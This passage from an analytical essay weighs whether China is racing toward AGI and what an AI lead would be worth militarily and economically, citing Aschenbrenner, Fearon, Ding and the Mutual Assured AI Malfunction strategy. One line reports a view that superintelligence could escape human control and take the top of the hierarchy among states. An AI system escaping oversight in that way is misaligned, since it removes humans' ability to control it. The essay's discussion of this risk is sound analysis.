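The same doubt applies to the whole public record. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". But thousands of local officials read Chinese policy documents to learn what to fund, so if the government wrote "robots" and meant "AGI", those officials would mostly fund robots.

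China could run a small secret AI programme under secret instructions, but a large one would be harder to hide because it would need a great many chips and a lot of electricity, and well-known researchers might stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb. Nothing similar has happened in Chinese AI, where leading companies still publish detailed technical reports. The official texts therefore suggest that Beijing mainly wants useful AI, though it could also have a modest hidden programme.

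### Money and chips

Chinese spending on AI is large, but little of it looks like a sprint to AGI. The "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent only about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but the money was also meant for robotics, biological manufacturing and new materials. Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced the same month, was supposed to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone.

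The difference in scale is clear from the industry ministry's funding round, whose projects under the heading of general AI called for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025. In draft export rules published in October 2026, the Chinese government used 10²⁶ training calculations as one mark of an advanced model, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If those 1,024 chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed, a single training run of that size would take almost eight years.

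One objection is that China may say it prefers useful robots only because it cannot buy enough chips for AGI. In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among many small data centres.

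The order of events also suggests a real preference for practical uses. The State Council was already heavily emphasizing them in 2017, five years before Washington restricted sales of the best AI chips. American Affairs says Americans should consider that Beijing may have sincerely chosen to spread AI widely and is not just settling for second best. The chip shortage matters more among companies. Chan thinks Chinese developers focus so hard on efficiency largely because they have to.

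The H200 decision is the nearest thing to an experiment on China's motives, because Washington relaxed its limits on chip exports and Beijing held most of the chips back. Suppose a government racing to AGI would have had a one-in-five chance of doing this, and a government not racing a three-in-five chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance that China is racing from one in two to one in four. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make a race more likely.

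Two things weaken this argument. A government that expected AGI in 2040 might sensibly build its own chip industry first, so the decision is evidence only against a sprint to AGI, and China could still be in a longer race. Holding back the chips also hurt China's best developers less than it seems, because people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that these developers still train their most advanced models largely on newer Nvidia chips abroad.

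Counting chips would also miss a programme that took a different route to AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that China's top state-funded institutes were not only training large models but also investigating ways to reach AGI by putting AI into the physical world, where it can learn from experience. Wuhan is the test site, and the plan is to extend the system nationwide. Its purposes include faster scientific discovery, more efficient factories and easier state supervision of social life, so growth and Party control are both among the motives.

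Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knows exactly how much China spends on its research. We therefore can't rule out that it is investing heavily in alternatives to language models. These alternatives give Beijing a fallback if today's language models turn out to be a dead end, but a government that thought AGI was only a few years away would probably invest far more in the method that currently works best.

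### What the founders want

Several Chinese founders talk about AGI as ambitiously as founders in California do. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, wants his company to lead the world. But Baidu's Robin Li said that today's best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there, and 01.AI, the start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, has retreated from building large models of its own.

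Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has given the clearest reason for wanting AGI. He expects it to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. Since wages make up about half of the world's GDP, he reasons, AGI would create the largest industry in the world. In September 2025 he added that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Wu's argument is about the size of a market and does not depend on competition with the United States.

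The term "AGI" also causes confusion. At WAIC, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers generally use it for AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. The term is also a marketing slogan. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes it is "all about bubbles".

Johnson treats Wu's statement as a sign of what the Chinese state believes, but ambitious founders would say such things under either reading. Their words would be better evidence if officials had acted on them. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The final report promoted AI Plus, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI built in, but it contains no sign that Liang got help with AGI, if he asked for it.

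The line between the companies and the state has become less clear since then. By July 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin and colleagues, and the company's valuation rested partly on the expectation of long-term government support. Central and local governments also want shares in other start-ups. Founders who plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership puts off foreign customers.

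A state that owns part of DeepSeek is at least willing to back a company whose founder wants AGI. But the investment is only weak evidence that Johnson is right, since a government with no interest in AGI would also have reason to invest in China's most famous AI company.

### Giving models away

Chinese companies mostly decided for themselves to release their many free models, so the releases are weaker evidence against a race than if the government had made the decision. A government that thought a lead in AI would be decisive should not want Americans to have its best models. Developers at WAIC said that they had felt no official pressure to close their models and kept them open for commercial reasons. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so companies look for growth abroad, where free models attract users. Yoon adds in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful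 AI models* that programmers around the world improve an open model without its maker having to pay them.

The government has encouraged openness, and Xi made it a central theme of his speech at WAIC. Loke and Graylin take this to mean that Beijing rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides everything. In the month before the speech, however, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relied on a Reuters report. One proposal was to punish theft or leaks of AI systems under national security law.

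In October the government published the draft export rules. They cover 23 AI technologies, including model weights, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. Accounts differ on which models the rules would apply to. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says they would apply to models that were trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or social stability, and that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam treats the important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both meet the two-trillion-parameter threshold.

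Under the draft, foreigners could still use many of China's models over the internet, technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply if it wanted to. The commerce ministry says it wants to stop criminals and other hostile groups from using the models to attack power grids, defence companies and government systems.

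These rules are evidence that the frontier matters more to Beijing than Chan's testimony suggests. The ranking test would cover a model because it is better than its competitors, even if it is no more dangerous than last year's leading model. A wish to protect China's relative position explains this better than a wish to prevent attacks, although the motive could also be commercial, since the same package covers solar panels and biotechnology.

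### The armed forces

Chinese military writers describe armies as first mechanising and then "informatising", or linking their weapons and sensors through digital networks. The next stage is "intelligentised" warfare (*zhinenghua*), in which AI helps commanders make sense of information and choose a response faster than the enemy can, while machines do more of the scouting and fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

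*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts that the Chinese armed forces and state defence companies awarded in 2020. It estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1 per cent of the official defence budget. Autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and logistics were among the main uses. In 2025 another CSET team reviewed more than 2,800 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the winners were civilian technology companies and universities.

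Both figures leave a lot out, because the armed forces do not publish their most secret contracts, and the $1.6 billion estimate also predates the boom in large language models. Even so, the contracts are good evidence of a military motive, since an army buys software that recognises tanks to fight better, whatever else its government wants from AI.

They say almost nothing about AGI, because recognising a tank does not require it. An army would sign such contracts under either reading.

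Computer security, however, gives the armed forces a reason to want the most capable general models. Chinese officials fear that the United States could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to two sources in a Reuters report cited by Outlook India. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has argued that China should build its own equivalent. A government with this fear would have to keep up with the best American models even if it had no interest in AGI.

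### How the answer could change

The evidence up to the spring of 2026 fits Chan's account better than Johnson's. Chinese agencies were paying for AGI research, as Johnson says, but the central government had not concentrated money or chips on it and had kept out most of the American chips it was offered. Growth, control and independence explain its decisions well. The case for primacy as a separate motive depends more on the wording of speeches and on the new export rules.

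Events since then have made the two accounts harder to tell apart. Claude Mythos gave Beijing a military reason to want the best models, the state acquired part of DeepSeek, and the export rules treated a model's rank in the world as something to protect. ChinaTalk warned in 2025 that its verdict might not last, and named two signs of a change: a new tone in public statements and a drastic concentration of resources. The export rules might count as a new tone, but there is still little public evidence of such a concentration.

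Several developments would support Johnson's view. Beijing could set a date and a budget for AGI, or combine the best companies' computing power in one national project. Leading researchers could stop publishing. Regulators could exempt frontier developers from the content rules that still slow other companies down, which would mean that winning had become more important to Beijing than control.

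Chan's reading would be more convincing if the final export rules gave open models automatic licences in practice, or if companies with plenty of chips still chose to use them to serve customers.

The most useful evidence will come when the chip shortage eases, because necessity will then explain less of what China does. SMIC is likely to expand its production of advanced chips, and the government is working with Huawei and other designers to decide who gets that capacity. Huawei planned to have its Atlas 950, a system that links up to 8,192 chips, fully in service in the last quarter of 2026. Paul Triolo, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' account, expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud providers, telephone companies and other organisations that need all-Chinese equipment. If most of the new chips go to them, Beijing is probably still putting everyday use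 and self-reliance first. If the government sends tens of thousands of chips to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI for a single training run, Johnson's case will be much stronger.

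## What a lead in AI would be worth

American AI developers are probably six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. In most industries a lead of that size would bring some extra sales, but people who argue for racing China assume that in AI it could bring lasting power over every other country.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, described Bostrom's standard as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a state that would be destroyed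 along with its rivals could not control them.

The reading group looked for precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but European diseases and many local rebels helped them. The participant who had given Bostrom's standard also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by bombing Soviet cities before Moscow had atomic weapons. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States did have an atomic monopoly for four years, but it could not dictate terms to Moscow.

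Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought the speed of change mattered most. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. If the change came slowly, others would have time to adjust. He also thought a company that rich was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's, which is one reason the argument is usually about states.

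### From faster research to military power

The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he published a 165-page series of essays and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. This gave him a financial interest in people taking AGI seriously, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

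In *Situational Awareness* (chapter II, "From AGI to Superintelligence"), Aschenbrenner begins by arguing that AI could change the world by automating AI research alone, which people do on computers and which needs no robots. Once a model can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. He estimates that the chips available in the late 2020s could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company when he wrote.

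He estimates that better methods already cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, or 100,000 over a decade. He expects the automated researchers to make a decade of such progress in one year, and considers this tenfold speed-up a cautious guess given about a million times more research effort.

This is how a lead of months could become a lead of years. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its rival does:

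Lead in years of ordinary progress = head start × speed-up = 0.5 × 10 = 5

When the rival reaches the point the leader had reached six months earlier, the leader's models are five years ahead by the old rate of progress. But if the rival can follow the same path, it will have those models in another six months. The leader has to use its advantage before then.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. In a very rapid takeoff, he thinks a few months might be enough. He imagines the new systems doing weapons research and making a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided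 weapons, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

The coalition had already built its better weapons, however, and trained people to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI development is already automated to some extent. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages of this process have arguably begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. But AI can do much of this work without making progress ten times faster.

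The reason is that the remaining human work holds everything else up. If AI did part of the job instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the most that research could speed up would be:

Maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work still done at human speed

Automating 70 per cent of the work would make research at most 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require automating at least 90 per cent. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and says that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate. He guessed that models in 2026 or 2027 would be early versions of an automated researcher and that the tenfold speed-up would come by 2028, so the evidence from late 2026 cannot refute him yet.

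The supply of chips for experiments is another limit, because researchers test ideas by training models and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck. He expects the automated researchers to get ten times as much out of each chip by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models and predicting results well enough to skip many experiments. His friend James Bradbury makes the good objection that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. If extra researchers were enough, the academics should have made a bigger difference.

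Ideas may also become harder to find. Aschenbrenner agrees that they do, but argues that a millionfold increase in research effort would more than make up for it, at least for a while. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gives some support to his view that progress could be fast. More than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. However, they were judging a situation that nobody has seen.

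The gap between the United States and China is a more useful measure of their rivalry than the share of code that AI writes. If the American lead were self-reinforcing, the gap should keep growing. Instead, it seemed to shrink in early 2026 before growing again. Aschenbrenner would predict the recent growth, but China's shortage of chips and the timing of new releases could also explain it. A gap that went well beyond a year and kept widening would be much stronger evidence.

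### Would theft and copying erase the lead?

Aschenbrenner thinks theft could erase an American lead. In 2024 he said it was trivial for China to break into American AI companies, and he expected it to steal their key methods unless security improved quickly. He thinks China could use those methods without the unwritten skills of the engineers who developed them, which some people consider essential. Chinese engineers already know how to train large models, he argues, and a colleague could explain the missing ideas in an hour's phone call.

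It would be worse for the United States if China stole the weights of an automated researcher. China would not need to train its own, and both countries could start speeding up their research at about the same time. If China took fewer precautions, it could even finish first.

Still, theft would wipe out only the lead in software, not the lead in hardware, and a stolen model needs chips to run on. If the leading American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, they could run about sixteen times as many copies of the same model. They could also run more experiments, which matters a great deal if progress is limited mainly by the number of experiments.

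A follower can benefit from distillation and open weights only while the leader lets outsiders use its models. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to keep its best model private. Outsiders could then neither question the model millions of times nor download it, so the copying that has kept Chinese companies close might stop when the lead became most valuable. Spies might still steal the model, but it would become outdated sooner. If research went ten times faster, a month-old model would be as far behind as a ten-month-old model is today.

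Copying therefore makes the present lead less valuable than it looks, but it is weaker evidence about the value of a lead during a rapid takeoff. Rendall and colleagues note that some researchers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. That would require repeated thefts from companies trying hard to prevent them.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

China has nuclear weapons, so the leader in AI could not treat it as the coalition treated Iraq. Nuclear deterrence relies on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove that ability. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sneak up on and sabotage weapons, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

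James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of people and machines would have to carry out the plan exactly, without a realistic rehearsal.

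Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the attacker must hit 200 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. If the chance for each target were 99.9 per cent, complete success would still be only about 82 per cent likely, and the attacker might lose several cities if it failed. In reality one fault could affect many weapons at once, so these figures could be too high or too low, and the attacker could not find out which by testing.

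The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and cutting their control systems off from other networks. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, suggesting that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Missile defence has a similar problem, because missiles can change course unpredictably and bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

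Fearon also explains why a much richer state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

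Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. They give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and quote a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to overwhelm any enemy system. Fearon anticipated this kind of reply. He says that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no way to plan against it, and racing to acquire it makes little sense either, because no one could safely trust even their own government with such power.

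A better reason to doubt Fearon is that his countermeasures all take time, and a country that made five years of progress in six months might act before the defender had finished building them. But the leading country's own weapons and sensors would also take time to build, even if AI designed them. It would also have to risk its cities on an AI system's forecast that an untested plan would work. A cautious president would probably refuse, which makes a deliberate first strike unlikely even if the technology improves a great deal.

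Fear of such a strike could be dangerous anyway. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two of Fearon's fellow contributors to the collection, stress that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), by Goldstein and Salib, scholars of law and philosophy, describes what a frightened state might do. It could let more officers order a launch, in case drones killed the president. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Either step would help preserve deterrence but raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

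A secure nuclear deterrent protects only what a state could credibly risk nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader in AI to win more proxy wars and to use force more freely in places such as the South China Sea. They think that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Fearon agrees that better AI might help a state seize or hold less vital territory. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which AI could help disable American forces in the region. But even there, he expects AI to favour the defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

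The most likely military benefit of a lead in AI is therefore an advantage in limited conflicts. That would matter a lot to Taiwan and its neighbours, but it is much less than a decisive strategic advantage.

### Buying time for safety

Aschenbrenner's second reason for wanting a long lead is that developers may need to slow down during the takeoff to make sure they can control AI far more capable than themselves. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months, or move much of its compute from making AI stronger to making it safer, but a two-month lead would be too short for this. He adds that once American victory was clear, the United States could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

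This argument is a reply to people who say that anyone worried about safety should oppose racing. But the United States does not have a two-year lead, and pausing for six months would use up most or all of the lead it has. A government also cannot use the same six months both to work on safety and to build an unbeatable advantage.

A national lead also does not give every company room to slow down. An American developer nine months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American developer, which will not necessarily pause with it. The US government could order them all to wait, but then the extra safety would come from regulation, and the lead would only reduce the risk of China catching up in the meantime.

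The RAND collection also includes opposing views on how fast the race should be. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither country knows what the other's AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument relies on openness, but it is hard to see why two governments would become more open about a technology they expected to decide which of them prevailed.

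### Power from widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, who helped develop the test for strategic assets, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that states gain the most power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, which are useful in many industries. These gains take decades, because factories have to be redesigned and people have to learn new skills. The country that spreads the technology most widely therefore benefits most, even if it was not the first to have it. Ding rejects the common view that power goes to the country that invents a new technology or dominates the industry making it.

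The industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century is one of his main examples. Germany had the best chemical industry in the world and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. American science was well behind, and only one American won the Nobel Prize in chemistry between 1901 and 1930. But the United States was better at spreading the use of machine tools, which shape metal parts so precisely that one part can replace another. Their use spread from gunmaking to the making of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, most of them competent rather than brilliant, and professional associations agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. By 1914 the United States was the leading industrial power.

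A huge domestic market, rich natural resources and millions of immigrants also helped the United States, so this one case cannot show how much of its rise came from spreading machine tools. But it shows that a country can overtake its rivals without leading in the most advanced science.

China's emphasis on everyday use looks sensible from this point of view, but the evidence on whether China is good at it is mixed. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and in late 2025 a larger share of working-age Americans than Chinese used AI. However, China's lead in factory robots suggests that it can spread technology well.

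AI could spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to be rewired and workers trained before they could use electricity, whereas an AI agent might learn a company's procedures and start work with little help. Adoption could then take months instead of decades.

### A better model or faster adoption

A simple example shows when each advantage matters more. State A has the better model but adopts it slowly. State B's models are six months behind, and B adopts them twice as fast. Suppose that:

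- Each country's best model would raise its national output by 4 per cent after a year if every workplace used it fully, by 8 per cent after two years, and so on.
- Each year another 5 per cent of workplaces start using AI in A, and another 10 per cent in B.
- B has nothing to adopt until its first model arrives, six months after A's.

The gain in output is the model's potential gain multiplied by the share of workplaces using it. After five years, A has a model that could raise output by 20 per cent, and a quarter of its workplaces use it, so its output is 5 per cent higher. B's model could raise output by 18 per cent, but 45 per cent of its workplaces use it, so its output is 8.1 per cent higher.

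| Years since A's first model | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 36.1% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 78.0% |

B overtakes A after about 20 months and stays ahead for almost 18 years. At the end of that period, every workplace in B uses AI and A has nearly caught up in adoption, so A's better model puts it slightly ahead again. The 20 months do not depend on how fast the models improve or on the exact pace of adoption, as long as B adopts AI twice as fast as A and both countries still have workplaces without it.

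Suppose Aschenbrenner is right and each country's models start improving ten times faster once they reach the level A reached after two years. A gets there first and regains the economic lead within weeks. Six months later its gain is 3.5 per cent and B's is 1.6. But B's research then speeds up too, and shortly after the third year B is ahead again. The speed-up gives A an advantage for about a year, which would be decisive only if A used it to do something B could not undo, such as crippling B's data centres.

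But if AI could install itself, both countries might adopt it equally fast, and A would always stay six months ahead. A would also do better in any contest that depended on a single user. An intelligence agency looking for weaknesses in foreign software needs the best model, and the number of factories using AI makes little difference to its work. A country could therefore lead in cyberattacks while falling behind economically.

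The example leaves out differences in population, wealth and the quality of each country's workers. It also treats every improvement as equally useful. A hospital might accept a model that makes one mistake in a thousand but not one that makes ten, so B's cheaper or older model might be worth nothing there, however quickly B could adopt it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead could become decisive, the country behind would have a strong reason to stop the leader before that happened. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on this idea with Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, warned against trying to win through a monopoly on superintelligence.

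In their view, a country that alone had superintelligence might overpower others as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs, a comparison quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Rivals would act to prevent this. They might begin by spying on the project, then quietly damage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Knowing this, no government would try for a monopoly. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to a bid for monopoly, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

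A rival would first have to detect a bid for monopoly. This is harder than spotting a missile launch, because a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one answering customers' questions. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could show what computing power is being used for. A rival would probably need spies or inspectors. It would also have to decide which improvement counted as a bid for monopoly, since models get better in many small steps. If research had sped up tenfold, the leader would make almost two years' worth of ordinary progress while the rival spent ten weeks deciding.

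An attack might not work either. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme. The leader can keep copies of its models in several places, spread its work across many data centres and strengthen its defences. Damaging one training run might delay the programme by only a few weeks. Bombs could do more, but the attacker would have to find all the important sites, and other countries might be hosting some of them.

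Secret sabotage is also a poor way to deter anyone. If an attack looks like a technical fault, the victim may fix it and carry on without realising it was a warning. If the attacker admits what it did, it invites retaliation. Mueller points out that states trying to protect their AI projects cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker they might never identify.

Escalation is another danger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looked like harmless research. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to act. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat that is credible only at the last moment would do little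 to discourage a rival from getting close to superintelligence.

Companies' behaviour suggests that any such deterrence is weak so far. Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and Alibaba calls superintelligence its ultimate goal. Neither seems worried that announcing the aim will bring an attack on its data centres. Each country's government may not believe that the other country is close to success. If so, deterrence will not be properly tested until one of them changes its mind. The country that is behind will then have more reason to attack than the country that is ahead. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous".

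## Why rivalry is said to make abandonment unlikely

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this reply to illustrate the usual criticism of such proposals.

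Behind such replies is a general argument that neither of two rivals will abandon a powerful capability while the other might keep it. Abandonment means stopping altogether, which goes much further than slowing down or accepting limits. The argument has five steps, and there is a serious objection to each:

1. No authority stands above states, so nobody can make a government keep a promise to stop. However, governments keep many promises that nobody enforces, because breaking them would cost more than it gained. If one side started work again, for example, the other would too. The lack of a world government explains why a promise is not enough on its own, but not why a government would want to break it.
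2. AI adds to a state's power. That is reasonable for the AI that companies sell today, but it may be false for superintelligence, because a system that its owner cannot control adds nothing to the owner's power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Nathan Sears's point that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to everyone is also a threat to every state.
3. Rivals judge gains relatively, so neither will accept a bargain that lets the other pull ahead. But a government that cared only about its relative position would not mind a disaster that ruined both countries equally. Real governments want to survive, and a danger to both gives them a common interest.
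4. Neither government can be sure that the other has stopped. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. But a government does not need certainty. It needs enough confidence to make stopping the better bet, and a very large secret project would be hard to hide.
5. Each government therefore continues, whatever the other does. This does not follow from the rest. A government may well continue if its rival does, but it might not if its rival had really stopped. That depends on whether it would rather have the capability alone or live in a world where neither country has it.

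### The realists

The argument draws on realism, a school of international relations that explains states' behavior mainly by their power and their fear of one another.

In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that a great war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the state that leads it. He thought challengers rose mostly through growth at home, which the leading state could do little about. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), also began with the fact that states grow at different rates. He expected a rising state to try to change the rules once it thought it would gain more than it would lose, and the leading state to find its position increasingly expensive to defend.

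If Organski and Gilpin are right, neither a leader nor a challenger can ignore a technology that might greatly speed up the other's growth. But their theories allow for some restraint. In Organski's theory, the challenger has to be dissatisfied. In Gilpin's, states weigh costs against benefits, so they might turn down a technology that could destroy its owner.

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and have nobody to protect them, so their safest course is to gain as much power as they can. He called this theory offensive realism. Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the book "a major theoretical advance" but questioned its pessimism.

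Defensive realists think states mainly want to survive and keep what they have. If a state's rival stopped developing AI, they would expect the state to stop too if it felt safe enough, whereas offensive realists would expect it to seize the lead. Katzke and Futerman use defensive realism because Americans who favour a race usually say they want to prevent Chinese domination, not achieve American domination. That is a fair description of many of them, but the US government's AI Action Plan uses the phrase "global dominance", which sounds more like Mearsheimer's offensive realism.

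Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 book chapter *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applied offensive realism to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy. Unlike the loser of an ordinary arms race, the loser of a race for superintelligence might not get the chance to try again. That would make racing much more tempting if a lead in AI could bring dominance over a nuclear-armed rival, which is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy if it escaped human control.

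### The chip controls as a security dilemma

The dispute over chips shows how two governments can make each other feel less safe without either planning an attack. The American export controls of 2022 gave Beijing a reason to work harder at making its own chips. Washington loses leverage as those chips improve, and American officials have kept tightening the controls. Each new rule gives Beijing another reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

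*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws on Robert Jervis's argument that security dilemmas are worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI chips are an extreme case because they serve both purposes. The other side's strength is also hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and that both sides might go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

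Fear explains only part of the two countries' behaviour. The Biden administration sought the largest possible lead in advanced chips, which is more than self-defence requires, and China wanted its own chip industry before the US export controls began. A US government caught in a security dilemma would also probably not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

The episode is good evidence that each government reacts to the other's restrictions. It is much weaker evidence that each would keep developing advanced AI regardless of what the other did. Neither has halted its most advanced AI projects, so nobody has seen how the other would respond.

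### Two games

Since there is no such case to study, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the debate is about which of two simple games describes AI.

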